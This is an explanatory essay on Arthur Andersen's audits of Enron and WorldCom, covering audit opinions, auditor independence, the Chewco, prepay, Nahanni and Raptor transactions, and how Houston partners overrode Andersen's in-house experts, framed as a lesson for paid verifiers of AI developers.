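# Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron and WorldCom, and what they imply for paid verifiers of AI developers

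## What does an auditor promise, and who were Andersen's two clients?

Arthur Andersen LLP was a Chicago accounting firm and, until 2002, one of the "Big Five" firms that audited most large American companies. Its clients included Enron, an energy trader in Houston, and WorldCom, a telecommunications carrier in Mississippi. Andersen certified both companies' accounts in years when they were wrong by billions of dollars. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 and WorldCom in July 2002, and Andersen gave up auditing public companies at the end of August 2002. The two audits are now standard cases for asking how far outsiders can trust a checker paid by the company it checks. The same question arises when AI developers publish figures about their own research that few outsiders can test.

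### The audit opinion

US securities law requires publicly traded companies to file annual accounts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator. An independent certified public accountant must audit those accounts. The auditor then signs an opinion, a statement rarely longer than a page, on whether the accounts fairly present the company's finances.

Andersen made two assertions in its reports on Enron, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Michael Odom, CPA* (2008), a disciplinary order against one of the firm's partners. The first was that Enron's accounts were fair, in all material respects, under generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP). These are the conventions, rules and procedures for accounting in the United States, issued by a private body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board. They determine, for example, whether a company may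 record a payment as an asset. The second assertion was that Andersen had followed generally accepted auditing standards (GAAS), which a committee of the accountants' professional institute wrote. These cover matters such as how many of those payments the auditor must trace back to a contract.

The two assertions can come apart. A careful audit may miss a well-made forgery, and a careless one may approve accounts that happen to be right. At Enron, according to the Odom order, both were false. The SEC reached the same view of Andersen's report on WorldCom's 2001 accounts in the SEC's *In the Matter of Melvin Dick, CPA* (2008). (Both partners settled without admitting or denying the findings.)

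An auditor with no reservations about a company's accounts gives an unqualified opinion. The U.S. Supreme Court described the alternatives in *United States v. Arthur Young & Co.* (1984). In a qualified opinion, the auditor accepts the accounts except for a stated departure from GAAP or a material uncertainty. In an adverse opinion, the auditor rejects them as unfair. In a disclaimer, the auditor declines to reach a conclusion, usually for lack of information. The Court noted that anything short of an unqualified opinion could alarm shareholders and lenders and seriously harm the company.

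Even an unqualified opinion is not a guarantee. Auditors test samples, and they look for errors that are "material", meaning large enough to affect an investor's decision. They give no opinion on whether the business is good or its share price sensible. In February 2002, under attack over Enron, Andersen (2002) reminded the public that the company prepares the accounts and the auditor's role is to express an opinion on them. That is correct but incomplete, because GAAS also required the auditor to plan the work to obtain "reasonable assurance" that the accounts contained no material misstatement, whether from fraud or honest error.

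People can also disagree about how much "fairly" adds to "GAAP". *Final Report of Neal Batson, Court-Appointed Examiner* (Batson, 2003), by the lawyer who investigated Enron's transactions for its bankruptcy court, cited a 1969 appeals court decision, *United States v. Simon*. The judges in that case treated fair presentation of the accounts as a whole as the critical test, and compliance with GAAP as persuasive but not conclusive evidence. GAAS supported this view by telling auditors to consider whether a transaction's substance differed materially from its form. Yet Batson allowed that, under the profession's own standards, accounts could perhaps comply with GAAP and still not faithfully represent a company's economic position. On a narrow reading, the auditor asks whether each entry fits a rule, while a broad reading also requires asking whether someone who read the whole set of accounts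 would come away with a true picture. Much of the argument over Enron depends on which reading one adopts. WorldCom is simpler, because the company recorded ordinary running costs as assets, which GAAP did not allow on either reading.

Shareholders, lenders and prospective investors rely on the auditor's opinion, and so do people inside the company. Enron was an Oregon corporation, and Batson explained that Oregon law let directors rely on information from public accountants if that reliance was reasonable. The auditor's approval could therefore reassure the board that was supposed to supervise the managers.

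### Independence, and who pays

In *Arthur Young*, a tax dispute, the Internal Revenue Service wanted papers in which the accounting firm Arthur Young had assessed the tax reserves of its client Amerada Hess, an oil company. A lower court had protected the papers, reasoning that companies would otherwise stop being frank with their auditors. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected that protection. The justices reasoned that a lawyer is the client's advocate, while an auditor owes ultimate allegiance to creditors, shareholders and the investing public, and that this "public watchdog" role requires "total independence from the client at all times". They added that an auditor cannot simply accept what managers say and must check matters personally, as far as possible.

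An auditor's independence has two parts. Independence in fact is a state of mind in which the auditor decides without bending to the client. Independence in appearance depends on what an informed outsider would conclude from the auditor's ties to the client. The US Supreme Court insisted on both, since accurate accounts are of little use to investors who do not believe them. In practice, rule-writers can police only ties that someone can observe. The profession's old independence rule, *ET Section 100*, is now in the rulebook of the PCAOB, the US audit regulator. Under this rule, for example, an audit firm loses its independence if its partners and professional staff together own more than 5 percent of a client's shares, or if one of them serves as the client's director, officer or employee.

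The ordinary audit fee also ties every auditor to its client. Federal law required companies to obtain an audit but created no public body to perform or fund it, so companies bought audits from private firms. This arrangement is practical because the company holds the books and must let the auditor in. The company also benefits from the audit, since investors and banks supply money more cheaply to a business whose figures they trust. Thousands of scattered shareholders, each with a small stake, would struggle to hire an auditor themselves. But under this client-pays model, the company also chooses the audit firm, negotiates the price and can switch to another firm. *Accounting's Big Lie*, published by the Project On Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog group, calls this a fundamental conflict of interest. Many audit firms, including Andersen, also sold consulting to the companies they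 audited.

The justices in *Arthur Young* were confident that auditors would fulfill their duty to the public under this arrangement. They reasoned that responsible managers would not risk a qualified opinion merely to hide a questionable tax position. This argument depends on the auditor being willing to issue a qualified opinion, and both auditor and client know that an opinion that can badly hurt the client can also end their relationship. The case was about access to papers, and the justices had no evidence on how often auditors resist pressure from clients.

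The audit committee could relieve some of this pressure. It is a group of outside directors, people with no management job at the company, who oversee its accounts and its auditor. GAAS required the auditor to discuss with the committee any disagreement with managers over disclosure, and to make sure its members knew how the company accounted for significant unusual transactions. From December 2000 a further standard called for a frank discussion of the quality of the company's accounting, not just its acceptability. In its court complaint against David Duncan, who led Andersen's Enron audits, the SEC (2008) set out the intended steps for an auditor who finds a disclosure inadequate. The auditor first insists that managers improve it, goes to the audit committee if they refuse, and issues a qualified opinion if the accounts still lack the information.

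### Layers of approval inside Andersen

Audit opinions carried the firm's name, so Andersen had its own reasons to stop a single partner from giving in to a client. Four groups could have a say in a large audit.

The engagement partner ran the audit and dealt with the client. Duncan held this post for Enron from 1997 until December 2001 and made the final decision on whether to issue an unqualified opinion. Melvin Dick led the 2001 audit of WorldCom, planning its scope and reviewing the staff's work. Andersen gave these partners wide discretion. C. E. Andrews, a senior Andersen executive, testified about the firm's records policy that Andersen relied on the engagement partner to judge what to do and when to ask for legal advice (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *Destruction of Enron-Related Documents by Andersen Personnel*, hearing record, 2002).

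A concurring review partner gave the audit a second reading. At Enron this was Michael Lowther, who also headed Andersen's energy audit division in Houston. The SEC's *In the Matter of Michael Lowther, CPA* (2008) describes his task as providing "additional assurance" that the accounts met GAAP and that Andersen's report met GAAS. A concurring reviewer works mostly from the audit team's file, and the value of the second reading depends heavily on how hard the reviewer questions that file.

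A practice director at Andersen was a regional partner who oversaw audit teams and had authority over difficult client issues. Michael Odom held the post for the Gulf Coast, which included Houston. Andersen's manual normally required consultation on issues that were significant or unusual, or that called for judgement. But according to the SEC, how closely the practice director became involved depended on how risky the engagement team judged the client to be. The team therefore influenced how closely its own work was reviewed.

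The Professional Standards Group (PSG) was Andersen's in-house group of accounting experts. Audit teams asked it how the rules applied to particular deals. An audit partner might face a new kind of transaction once in several years, whereas a central group could build up experience across many clients and keep the firm's answers consistent. The PSG gave advice but did not sign opinions, and the practice director had the authority to settle disputes over a client's accounting.

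Andersen also graded each client's risk every year with a tool called SMART. Enron's grade informed an annual meeting on whether to keep the company as a client. For any client with the highest risk grade, "maximum", Andersen's policy called for an expanded discussion of the risks before the audit went ahead.

### Enron and WorldCom

Enron, Andersen's largest client by 1999, was the largest marketer of natural gas and electricity in the United States. It reported annual revenue of more than $100 billion and ranked seventh on the Fortune 500 in 2000. By then, much of its reported profit came from its own estimates of gains in the value of its energy and technology investments, rather than from cash it had received. Its managers overstated earnings and cash flow and concealed debt, largely through transactions with special purpose entities (SPEs), separate legal entities that a company sets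 up for a single deal. In the year before the bankruptcy, its shares fell from more than $80 to less than $1.

WorldCom carried telephone and internet traffic around the world. It had grown by buying other companies, and it relied on a high share price to pay for them. Its largest expense was line costs, the fees it paid other carriers to use their networks. Many of its contracts with those carriers ran for years and required WorldCom to pay even for capacity it didn't use. It had signed them expecting growth in demand that did not come. When the industry turned down, WorldCom's revenue growth slowed, but it still owed the fees. According to the SEC, the company recorded about $3 billion of line costs as assets instead of expenses in 2001, which raised its reported profit for the year.

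Brickey (2003), in *Andersen's Fall from Grace*, a law review article on the firm's collapse, reconstructs the events of late 2001 almost day by day. The main dates for the two clients and their auditor are these:

- 1997: Duncan became engagement partner for Enron. He went on to sign unqualified opinions on its accounts for 1998, 1999 and 2000.
- February 2000: WorldCom's shares stood at $50. By the end of 2001 they had fallen to $14.
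- June 2001: Andersen settled SEC fraud charges over its audits of another client, Waste Management. It paid $7 million and neither admitted nor denied wrongdoing.
- 16 October 2001: Enron announced a quarterly loss of $618 million and told analysts that it would cut shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion. The SEC notified the company of an inquiry the next day.
- 2 December 2001: Enron filed for bankruptcy.
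- Early 2002: Andersen gave WorldCom an unqualified opinion on its 2001 accounts.
- June 2002: WorldCom disclosed that it had wrongly recorded billions of dollars of line costs as assets. It filed for bankruptcy in July.
- End of August 2002: Andersen closed its public audit practice. Its US workforce, once 28,000, had shrunk to fewer than 3,000.

Andersen staff destroyed large numbers of Enron-related documents in the autumn of 2001. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, but the Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 2005 because the jury instructions were faulty. Because the charge was obstruction, neither the conviction nor its reversal establishes whether Andersen audited Enron or WorldCom properly.

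## What was wrong in Enron's accounts, and what did Andersen know?

Four investigations examined Enron's accounts and Andersen's part in them, and their findings carry different weight. Batson, the bankruptcy court's examiner, took sworn testimony and wrote the fullest account. He often concluded that there was "sufficient evidence from which a fact-finder could conclude" that someone had acted wrongly, meaning that a court would let a jury (or sometimes a judge) decide the claim, even where other evidence pointed the opposite way. Two of the other accounts are complaints and contain only allegations. The SEC filed its *Complaint* (2008) against Duncan, the engagement partner, who settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The Texas State Board of Public Accountancy's *Petitioner's Amended Complaint* is from a disciplinary case against seven accountants who had worked on Andersen's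 audits. The earliest account, *Report of Investigation* (2002), is by Powers, Troubh and Winokur, a committee of Enron's directors. They could not compel anyone to testify and saw only some of Andersen's working papers. As directors, they also had a reason to stress that the board had relied on its auditor, although they criticized the board too.

### Andersen's "maximum risk" client

Andersen knew Enron was a dangerous client to audit. Every year Duncan and his team graded the company "maximum" risk. According to the SEC, the team also recorded in questionnaires on the risk of fraud that Enron put "undue emphasis on meeting earnings targets", used highly aggressive accounting, depended heavily on debt and had a "philosophy" of managing its earnings up or down. The team thought Enron's complex deals, and its deals with related parties (people or entities with close ties to the company),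 created an "extreme" or "very significant" risk of misreporting.

Under GAAS, this assessment should have changed the audit, because a higher risk of fraud calls for more and better evidence. An auditor who might accept a manager's explanation at a safe client should look for outside confirmation at a risky one. Andersen's grade therefore sets the standard for judging how it handled each deal below.

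### Chewco and the 3 percent test

A company normally consolidates the entities it controls, adding their debts, assets and results to its own. According to Powers and colleagues, an SPE could stay out of its sponsor's accounts if it met two conditions. Independent owners had to put in at least 3 percent of the SPE's capital and keep that money at risk throughout the deal, and those owners, not the sponsor, had to control the SPE. Money did not count as at risk if someone had guaranteed its return. SEC staff treated 3 percent as a minimum, and some deals needed more. The rest of the capital, up to 97 percent, could be debt, so a small amount of outside money could keep a large debt off the sponsor's balance sheet.

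Chewco failed this test. Its origins lay in JEDI, an investment partnership that Enron set up in 1993 with CalPERS, the California public employees' pension fund. Enron contributed $250 million in its own stock and CalPERS contributed $250 million in cash. Because the two controlled JEDI jointly, Enron did not consolidate it. In 1997 Enron wanted CalPERS to join a larger partnership and agreed to buy out CalPERS's share of JEDI for $383 million. Unless a new independent partner took that share, Enron would have to put JEDI's debts on its own balance sheet.

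Enron could not find one. Instead, Michael Kopper, an Enron employee who reported to the chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, set up Chewco to buy the share. Chewco had three sources of money:

- a $240 million loan from Barclays Bank, which Enron guaranteed
- a $132 million advance from JEDI itself
- about $11.5 million described as equity from Chewco's owners.

Three percent of $383 million is $11.49 million, so the deal had no margin for error. Barclays supplied nearly all of the equity too, by advancing about $11.4 million to two shell companies that stood behind Chewco. In the paperwork, these advances were "certificates" and the interest was "yield", which let Barclays treat the money as a loan while Enron treated it as equity. Powers and colleagues noted that this was not unusual in SPE deals at the time. The deal fell short of 3 percent because Barclays demanded about $6.6 million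 in cash as security, which JEDI, Enron's own partnership, wired to Barclays when the deal closed on 30 December 1997. That left at most $4.9 million of the equity at risk, or about 1.3 percent of the capital.

The last $125,000 came from Kopper and his domestic partner, William Dodson. Kopper worked for Enron, so his money was hardly independent, and it was not at risk for long. According to the Texas State Board of Public Accountancy, Chewco borrowed from JEDI nine days after the closing and paid a "management fee" of $141,438 to a company the two men owned.

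The investigators disagreed about the control condition. The Texas State Board of Public Accountancy alleged that Enron controlled Chewco through Kopper. Powers and colleagues were less sure, because Kopper had transferred part of his interest to Dodson and was not a senior officer who could act for Enron. But failing the 3 percent condition was enough by itself to require consolidation.

In November 2001 Enron restated its accounts to bring in Chewco and JEDI from 1997 onward. The restatement also brought in an SPE connected to LJM1, a partnership that Fastow managed. That SPE had supposedly protected Enron against a fall in its shares of an internet company, Rhythms NetConnections. Powers and colleagues give these effects:

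| Year | Net income first reported | Net income after restatement | Part of the cut due to Chewco and JEDI | Debt added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | $105 million | $77 million | $28 million | $711 million |
| 1998 | $703 million | $570 million | $133 million | $561 million |
| 1999 | $893 million | $645 million | $153 million | $685 million |
| 2000 | $979 million | $880 million | $91 million | $628 million |

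All of the added debt came from Chewco and JEDI.

Andersen reviewed the Chewco deal in 1997. Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, told Congress in December 2001 that the firm had known that $11.4 million came from a large financial institution and had concluded that the money met the 3 percent test. He said that nobody had told Andersen about the cash security. The working papers that Powers and colleagues saw neither confirm nor refute this claim. They show that Andersen knew JEDI had paid Chewco $16.6 million, which was the source of the security, and that Andersen had traced the payment to JEDI's records. Powers and colleagues could not tell whether this work should have led Andersen to the reserve accounts.

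The Texas State Board of Public Accountancy argued that proper checks would have exposed the problem. Its main target was Thomas Bauer, the partner who led the audit of the Enron subsidiary that managed JEDI. Bauer knew that an Enron employee would have an interest in Chewco. He read a loan agreement showing that Chewco's total equity was exactly 3 percent, which left no room for that employee's contribution. He also read the minutes of the meeting where Fastow told Enron's directors that Chewco was unaffiliated with Enron. Yet the board alleged that the audit file contained no record of any test of whether Chewco could stay off the balance sheet.

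Bauer did not see Chewco's documents. Enron told him that it had no access to them, although the loan and partnership agreements he had read gave Enron and JEDI a right to inspect Chewco's books. The Texas State Board of Public Accountancy held that he should have insisted on seeing the documents and, failing that, considered a disclaimer of opinion. This is the most damaging allegation about Chewco because it does not rely on hindsight. Even an auditor who did not suspect a secret cash reserve could see that he needed the outside investor's documents to verify outside equity. Andersen could also have learned of the reserve through its audit of JEDI, which had paid the cash.

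Enron's accounting for JEDI had another problem, which Enron did not hide from Andersen. The partnership held 12 million Enron shares. GAAP generally bars a company from recording a rise in its own share price as income, but Enron recorded its portion of JEDI's gains on those shares, using a formula it had apparently developed with Andersen in 1996. Powers and colleagues reported that Andersen's papers show $126 million of such gains in the first quarter of 2000. When the shares lost $94 million of their value in early 2001, Enron did not record its portion of the loss, roughly $90 million. Enron's accountants said Andersen had advised this because Enron had by then stopped recording the gains.

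### Prepays

In an ordinary prepaid commodity contract, a customer pays now for gas or oil that the seller will deliver later. The seller counts the payment as operating cash flow, meaning cash from its normal business. Investors and credit rating agencies watch this figure closely because it indicates whether reported profits are turning into cash.

Enron's "prepays" had three parties: Enron, a bank and an SPE that the bank sponsored. The SEC described how they worked:

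1. The bank paid Enron a large sum for future deliveries of a commodity.
2. Linked contracts sent the deliveries and payments around in a circle, so that changes in the commodity's price cancelled out and left Enron with no material gain or loss from them.
3. Enron promised to pay the bank's SPE more than it had received.

With the price risk gone, Enron had simply borrowed money and agreed to repay it with interest. But it reported the cash as operating cash flow and put the debt under "price risk management liabilities", a heading it also used for its trading business. The SEC alleged that Enron raised more than $5 billion in this way between 1997 and September 2001. Near the end of each reporting period, its managers decided how much operating cash flow they wanted to report, estimated the shortfall and arranged prepays to fill it. By Batson's count, prepays provided all of Enron's $1.2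 billion in operating cash flow for 1999 and $1.5 billion of the $4.8 billion it reported for 2000. Analysts at the rating agency Standard & Poor's told him that their discussions with Enron had led them to believe the prepays were sales of assets.

Andersen had told Enron that a prepay could count as trading rather than debt only if it met certain conditions, one of which was that the three parties be independent of each other. If the SPE was an arm of the bank, the circle of contracts contained only a lender and a borrower. The SEC alleged that the audit team accepted unsupported assurances from Enron's managers that the SPEs were independent, creditworthy businesses, and that its attempts to get confirmation from the SPEs were limited and late. To test their independence, Andersen needed to establish who owned and financed each SPE and whether it did any business apart from Enron's deals.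 The managers' assurances may have been false, but Andersen did not find out whether Enron met the condition Andersen had set.

Andersen also knew that readers of the accounts could not see the prepays. It suggested better disclosure before Enron issued its 1999 accounts, and again before the 2000 accounts. For the 2000 audit, Duncan proposed wording that another Andersen client, Aquila Energy, had used. It would have disclosed that Enron used "prepaid commodity contracts" and how much it owed on them. Enron's managers refused, and Andersen decided that the accounts were not materially misleading without it. According to the SEC, Duncan never told the audit committee about his recommendation or the managers' refusal. The outside directors who could have overruled the managers therefore did not know about the disagreement, and Duncan signed an unqualified opinion.

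Andersen in effect judged that the information would have been useful but was not material, which is hard to defend when the item it concerned had provided a whole year's operating cash flow.

### Project Nahanni

Even after an $800 million prepay in November 1999, Enron was about $500 million short of the cash flow target it had given the rating agencies for the year. It closed the gap with a deal called Project Nahanni. The SEC set out the steps:

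1. Around 17 December, Citigroup provided an SPE called Nahanni with $485 million in debt and $15 million in outside equity, which is exactly 3 percent of the total.
2. Nahanni bought $500 million of US Treasury bills, which are short-term government debt. It put them into Marengo, a new partnership that Enron consolidated, in return for a minority stake.
3. Around 29 December, Marengo sold the Treasury bills on Enron's instructions. Enron reported the proceeds as operating cash flow.
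4. Enron borrowed the cash from Marengo and used it to pay down $500 million of its reported debt. The new loan was between two parts of the same group, so it did not appear in the consolidated accounts.
5. Around 14 January 2000, Enron repaid Marengo. Marengo then paid Nahanni about $487.1 million, which covered the $485 million and a month's interest.

Enron recorded Citigroup's money on its balance sheet as a "minority interest" in a subsidiary rather than as debt. The deal accounted for 41 percent of Enron's reported operating cash flow for 1999. By Batson's figure, the prepays equaled all of that year's operating cash flow, so without the prepays and the Citigroup deal it would have been about negative $500 million. When the deal unwound in January, Enron recorded the outflow under investing activities, so it did not reduce operating cash flow for 2000.

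To count the sale of Treasury bills as operating cash flow, Enron had to claim that holding them was part of its "merchant" business of investing in energy and technology companies. It rewrote a footnote so that merchant investments included government securities. The SEC accepted that various aspects of the deal technically complied with GAAP, but alleged that the accounts were still misleading because they presented a one-month loan as part of Enron's regular business. This is an example of the dispute between the narrow and broad readings of "fairly".

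Nothing in these findings suggests that Enron hid Nahanni from Andersen. In an email of 6 December 1999, before the deal closed, an Andersen accountant described its purpose as selling Treasury bills to increase operating cash flow. Batson concluded that Andersen knew about the year-end sale and the quick repayment and still allowed Enron's treatment. A memo he cites as evidence describes the January repayment, although the memo is dated before the repayment happened. Andersen could have discovered the problem without further testing if it had asked whether someone reading the footnote would understand what had happened.

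### The Raptors

Enron recorded gains on its merchant investments as profit each quarter, so it would also have to record losses if the investments fell in value. By late 1999 they had risen sharply, and Enron wanted to protect the gains. A company normally does this with a hedge, paying an outsider to bear any future loss. Many of Enron's investments were too large and too hard to sell for an outsider to take on the risk, so Enron created four special-purpose entities (SPEs), known as the Raptors, to act as the outsider.

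Powers and colleagues described the first Raptor, Talon, in detail. LJM2, another partnership that Fastow managed, put in $30 million in April 2000 to meet the 3 percent test. Enron contributed its own shares and rights to shares, worth about $537 million, and a $50 million promissory note. Enron then paid Talon $41 million for a put option, the right to sell Talon 7.2 million Enron shares at $57.50 each six months later. Enron's shares were trading at $68, so the option would pay off only if they fell by more than $10. Talon had too little cash to honor the option in full if the price fell below about $47.

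The option served to move $41 million to LJM2. Talon treated the payment as income and passed it on, so LJM2 recovered its $30 million and made an $11 million profit. Because Talon classed this as a distribution of profit rather than a return of capital, the $30 million still counted as at risk. Talon agreed to cover Enron's losses on investments with a face value of about $734 million only after this distribution. LJM2 recovered its money from the other three Raptors in similar ways.

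If the investments fell in value, Talon would owe Enron money, but it had little to pay with except Enron's own stock. Wincenty Kaminski, who ran Enron's research group, explained the flaw to Batson with the example of a homeowner whose mortgage company requires insurance. The homeowner buys the policy from his wife, so nobody outside the household has taken on any risk.

Enron reported $1.5 billion in pre-tax earnings between July 2000 and September 2001, excluding the cost of closing the Raptors. Powers and colleagues calculated that it would have reported $429 million without the Raptors. Enron and Talon also dated their contracts 3 August 2000, when shares in Avici Systems, one of the investments the contracts covered, stood at a record $162.50. Documents from the time indicate that they agreed many of the contracts only in mid-September, after the shares had fallen to about $95. The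 earlier date let Enron offset almost $75 million of losses that had already happened.

The hedges failed once the investments and Enron's stock fell together. In early 2001 Enron supported the Raptors with more of its stock, while people at Andersen disagreed about whether Enron could combine strong Raptors with weak ones. Enron closed them all in September, which led to a $544 million after-tax charge, most of the quarterly loss it announced on 16 October. About $1 billion of the $1.2 billion cut in shareholders' equity corrected errors in how Enron had recorded the stock it gave the Raptors. Enron's accountants said Andersen had approved part of this accounting, but Andersen disputed that.

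Enron hid an important understanding that Talon would write no hedges until LJM2 had received its $41 million. This appeared nowhere in Talon's documents, and Batson found that the Enron accountant responsible had apparently concealed it from Andersen. But Andersen's accountants had worked closely on designing the structure, for which Andersen billed separately, and Talon's dependence on Enron stock was central to that design.

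The payments to LJM2 were also warning signs. The SEC pointed out that the price of the options exactly matched the return LJM2 was seeking, and that LJM2 earned more than 130 percent soon after signing. Enron then settled the options early, giving up protection it had supposedly just bought. The SEC alleged that Duncan should have asked why Enron kept making payments that made no economic sense. He also reviewed a footnote in which Enron claimed that the terms were reasonable compared with those an unrelated party would have accepted. GAAP allowed such a claim only if Enron could substantiate it, and the SEC alleged that Enron had no reasonable basis for making it.

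### The 2000 accounts and the audit committee

Batson grouped Enron's deals into six techniques. Three were prepays, minority-interest deals like Nahanni, and hedges like the Raptors. The other three were asset "sales" in which Enron kept nearly all the risk, tax deals that booked possible future savings as current profit, and borrowing through trusts supported by Enron stock. In 2000 the six techniques produced 96 percent of Enron's reported net income and 105 percent of its funds flow from operations, and allowed it to report debt of $10.2 billion instead of $22.1 billion. Andersen had helped with and approved all six.

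On these figures, Enron's net income for 2000 would have been about $40 million without the techniques, compared with $880 million after Enron's own restatement. The restatement corrected only the errors over Chewco, JEDI and LJM1. Batson counted everything he thought gave a misleading picture, whether or not each entry broke a specific rule, although he concluded that many did.

Andersen had made a similar calculation for its internal discussions, working out how much several of Enron's accounting methods had added to income in 1999 and 2000, and how much the LJM deals had contributed in 2000. Batson found that Andersen did not share this analysis with the audit committee. In February 2001 the team prepared a slide for the committee that described the judgements in Enron's accounting as "extreme", but the version the committee saw a week later used the word "significant".

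Duncan may have been franker in person. His notes suggest that he might have used the word "extreme" aloud, and that he had warned the committee a year earlier that others could take a different view of Enron's accounting. But when he gave that warning, he also assured the committee that Andersen was "on board with the company's positions or you would hear about them". That assurance was unreliable, since Andersen did not report Enron's refusal to disclose the prepays. Several committee members testified that they never learned how large the high-risk transactions were.

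### Andersen's defence

Berardino gave Andersen's side under oath in February 2002 (House Committee on Financial Services, *The Enron Collapse*, 2002). He pointed to signs in the directors' investigation that Enron had made secret side agreements, and suggested making it a felony to mislead auditors. He also objected that the directors had never interviewed Andersen's people, though he said Andersen had offered to help and was arranging interviews when Enron fired it. But Powers and colleagues wrote that Andersen had not allowed them to interview staff who knew about the deals.

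The claim that Enron deceived Andersen is most convincing for Chewco. If Andersen did not know about the $6.6 million in cash, it lacked the fact that decided how Chewco should have been accounted for. Several Andersen accountants told Batson that they would have rejected such deals had they known of agreements to return the outside equity. He accepted that Enron's officers had deceived Andersen, but he thought that a jury could still find that the firm had overlooked obvious risks. The deception explains why Andersen reached the wrong answer about Chewco, but not why it gave an answer after Enron refused to show it the papers.

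The defence covers only part of the problem with the Raptors. Enron concealed its promise to LJM2, which would have made the Raptors fail the 3 percent test. But even if LJM2's $30 million had stayed at risk, it could have absorbed only a small share of the losses on $734 million of investments. Andersen knew that Enron's own stock would have had to cover the rest.

Deception explains even less about the prepays. Enron may have misled Andersen about whether the banks' SPEs were independent, but Andersen understood the disclosure problem well enough to draft a remedy. Andersen cannot claim it was deceived about Nahanni, and it did not claim to have been deceived about the Rhythms hedge. Berardino told Congress that Andersen had simply been wrong in 1999 when it decided that the SPE used in that hedge met the test.

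Berardino also argued that investors cannot tell accounts that push GAAP to its limits from prudent ones, because both receive the same unqualified opinion. He proposed that auditors grade the quality of a company's accounting instead. This is a fair criticism of the opinion's format, but Andersen could already have conveyed its doubts by telling the audit committee what it thought or by qualifying its opinion.

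Andersen also argued that Enron's business decisions, rather than its accounting, caused the collapse. This is partly true, since Enron's investments lost close to $1 billion over five quarters, and no auditor caused those losses. Powers and colleagues did not investigate the causes of the bankruptcy, so their findings cannot settle how much each factor contributed. They did observe that the corrections of October and November 2001 destroyed the market's confidence, and Enron filed for bankruptcy less than a month after announcing the restatement. On 19 November it had told its bankers that it owed $38.1 billion, although its balance sheet showed debts of $13.0 billion. Enron lost money because of poor investments, but its accounts help to explain why lenders and shareholders kept supplying it with more. In any case, Andersen's opinion was on whether the accounts were fair, and the cause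 of the collapse has no bearing on that.

Andersen could also argue in court that Enron shared the blame, because its officers took part in the wrongdoing, and so should recover less from its auditor, or nothing. That defence would not show that the audits were sound. Batson considered two claims that Enron might bring. A negligence claim required only that Andersen had fallen short of professional standards, and Andersen had publicly acknowledged material errors. A claim that Andersen had aided the officers' breaches of duty required actual knowledge of their wrongdoing. Batson thought that a jury could infer such knowledge from Andersen's help with the deals and its clear understanding of their effect on the accounts. The evidence of knowledge is weaker than the evidence of negligence, since it depends on what Andersen's partners believed the officers were doing, and those officers had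 lied to them about some of the deals.

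## How did the Houston office override Andersen's own accounting experts?

Andersen's in-house accounting experts, the Professional Standards Group (PSG), objected to several of Enron's worst deals before they reached the accounts, but the partners in Houston went ahead anyway. Andersen's rules allowed this because the PSG only advised. The engagement partner decided what to accept from the client, and the regional practice director settled any dispute.

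### The power to decide

Andersen set out this arrangement in its audit manual. According to the SEC's order against Michael Odom, the practice director for the Gulf Coast, the manual gave practice directors "authority to oversee the resolution of client issues". That is a looser power than overruling the PSG, but somebody had to end a disagreement, and under the manual that person was a regional partner. The audit team had to consult the PSG, but the SEC's summary includes no requirement that the team follow the advice, or tell anyone outside the region if it didn't.

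According to the SEC, the Enron audit team reviewed the Raptors with Odom and with Michael Lowther, the concurring review partner, before Enron entered into them, and consulted both men about them throughout 2000 and 2001. So at least three partners, counting David Duncan, considered the structure. All three belonged to the regional practice that served Enron, the largest audit client in Houston, so their agreement was weaker evidence than three separate opinions would normally be.

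Local control dated back to the firm's founder, Arthur Andersen, who wanted each office to manage its own operations under firm-wide policies, according to a history of the firm on InformIT. He could still make the offices act as one firm because he owned most of it, but no later leader owned a majority.

The local partner knows the client's contracts and answers for the opinion, while an expert in Chicago must rely on the audit team's description of a deal. An expert who misunderstands the facts could push a company into the wrong accounting. These are reasons to let audit teams appeal against the PSG's advice, but they don't explain why the appeal should go to a partner in the client's own region.

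Andersen may have been the only national accounting firm that let a local office override its central experts. Frank (2002) made this claim in *When Foxes Guard the Hen House*, a letter to the *Journal of Accountancy*, and blamed the policy for Andersen's failures at both Enron and Global Crossing, another client. The letter is weak evidence because Frank, though a certified public accountant, was repeating what he had read in the press and cited no other firm's rules. Even if every large firm had the same rule, the events at Enron would show how an audit team could use it.

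### Objections in 1999 and 2000

On 28 May 1999 Benjamin Neuhausen, a Chicago partner in the PSG, emailed Duncan about a planned partnership that Enron's finance chief, Andrew Fastow, would run. The partnership became LJM1, which Enron used to hedge its shares in Rhythms NetConnections. Neuhausen called the idea "terrible from a business point of view", saw "conflicts of interest galore", and asked why any director in his or her right mind would approve it. He also listed accounting obstacles and warned that even if Enron got past them, Fastow's role would make the partnership a related party, so Enron would have to disclose their transactions every year.

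Batson, the bankruptcy examiner, accepted that an accountant is not responsible for a client's business decisions. But the conflict of interest also mattered for the accounts, because an auditor needs to know whether prices between a company and its own finance chief are real. Jeffrey McMahon, an Enron executive, later told Congress that his group had negotiated against Enron employees who represented the LJM partnerships. They all ultimately reported to Fastow, who set their pay and promotions.

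Enron went ahead with LJM1. Batson found no evidence that Andersen ever told the audit committee the extent of its internal concerns about these structures. As far as the evidence shows, the directors whose judgement Neuhausen was questioning never heard his objections.

Carl Bass, a Houston partner who worked for the PSG, began objecting the same year. A House committee released a series of his emails in 2002. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Auditor Complained About Enron in 1999*, Bass was uncomfortable that Enron was recording income on some transactions and using its own stock to back derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. The emails covered the Raptors and a venture with Blockbuster, the video rental chain, to offer video on demand. Bass described problems that such deals could cause, and some later occurred, but his warnings had no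 effect on the accounts.

On 4 February 2000, John Stewart, a senior partner in the PSG, wrote to Bass about the design that became the Raptors. Stewart believed the special purpose entity (SPE) was "nonsubstantive". An SPE without a substantive outside investment belonged in its sponsor's accounts. If Stewart was right, Enron would be buying protection from itself, and the hedges could not keep losses out of its results.

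Stewart was commenting on an early design, which Enron could have improved before the first Raptor received its outside money in April. But the finished entity still had the basic weakness of depending on Enron's own shares to pay Enron's claims. Duncan's team, Odom and Lowther accepted it.

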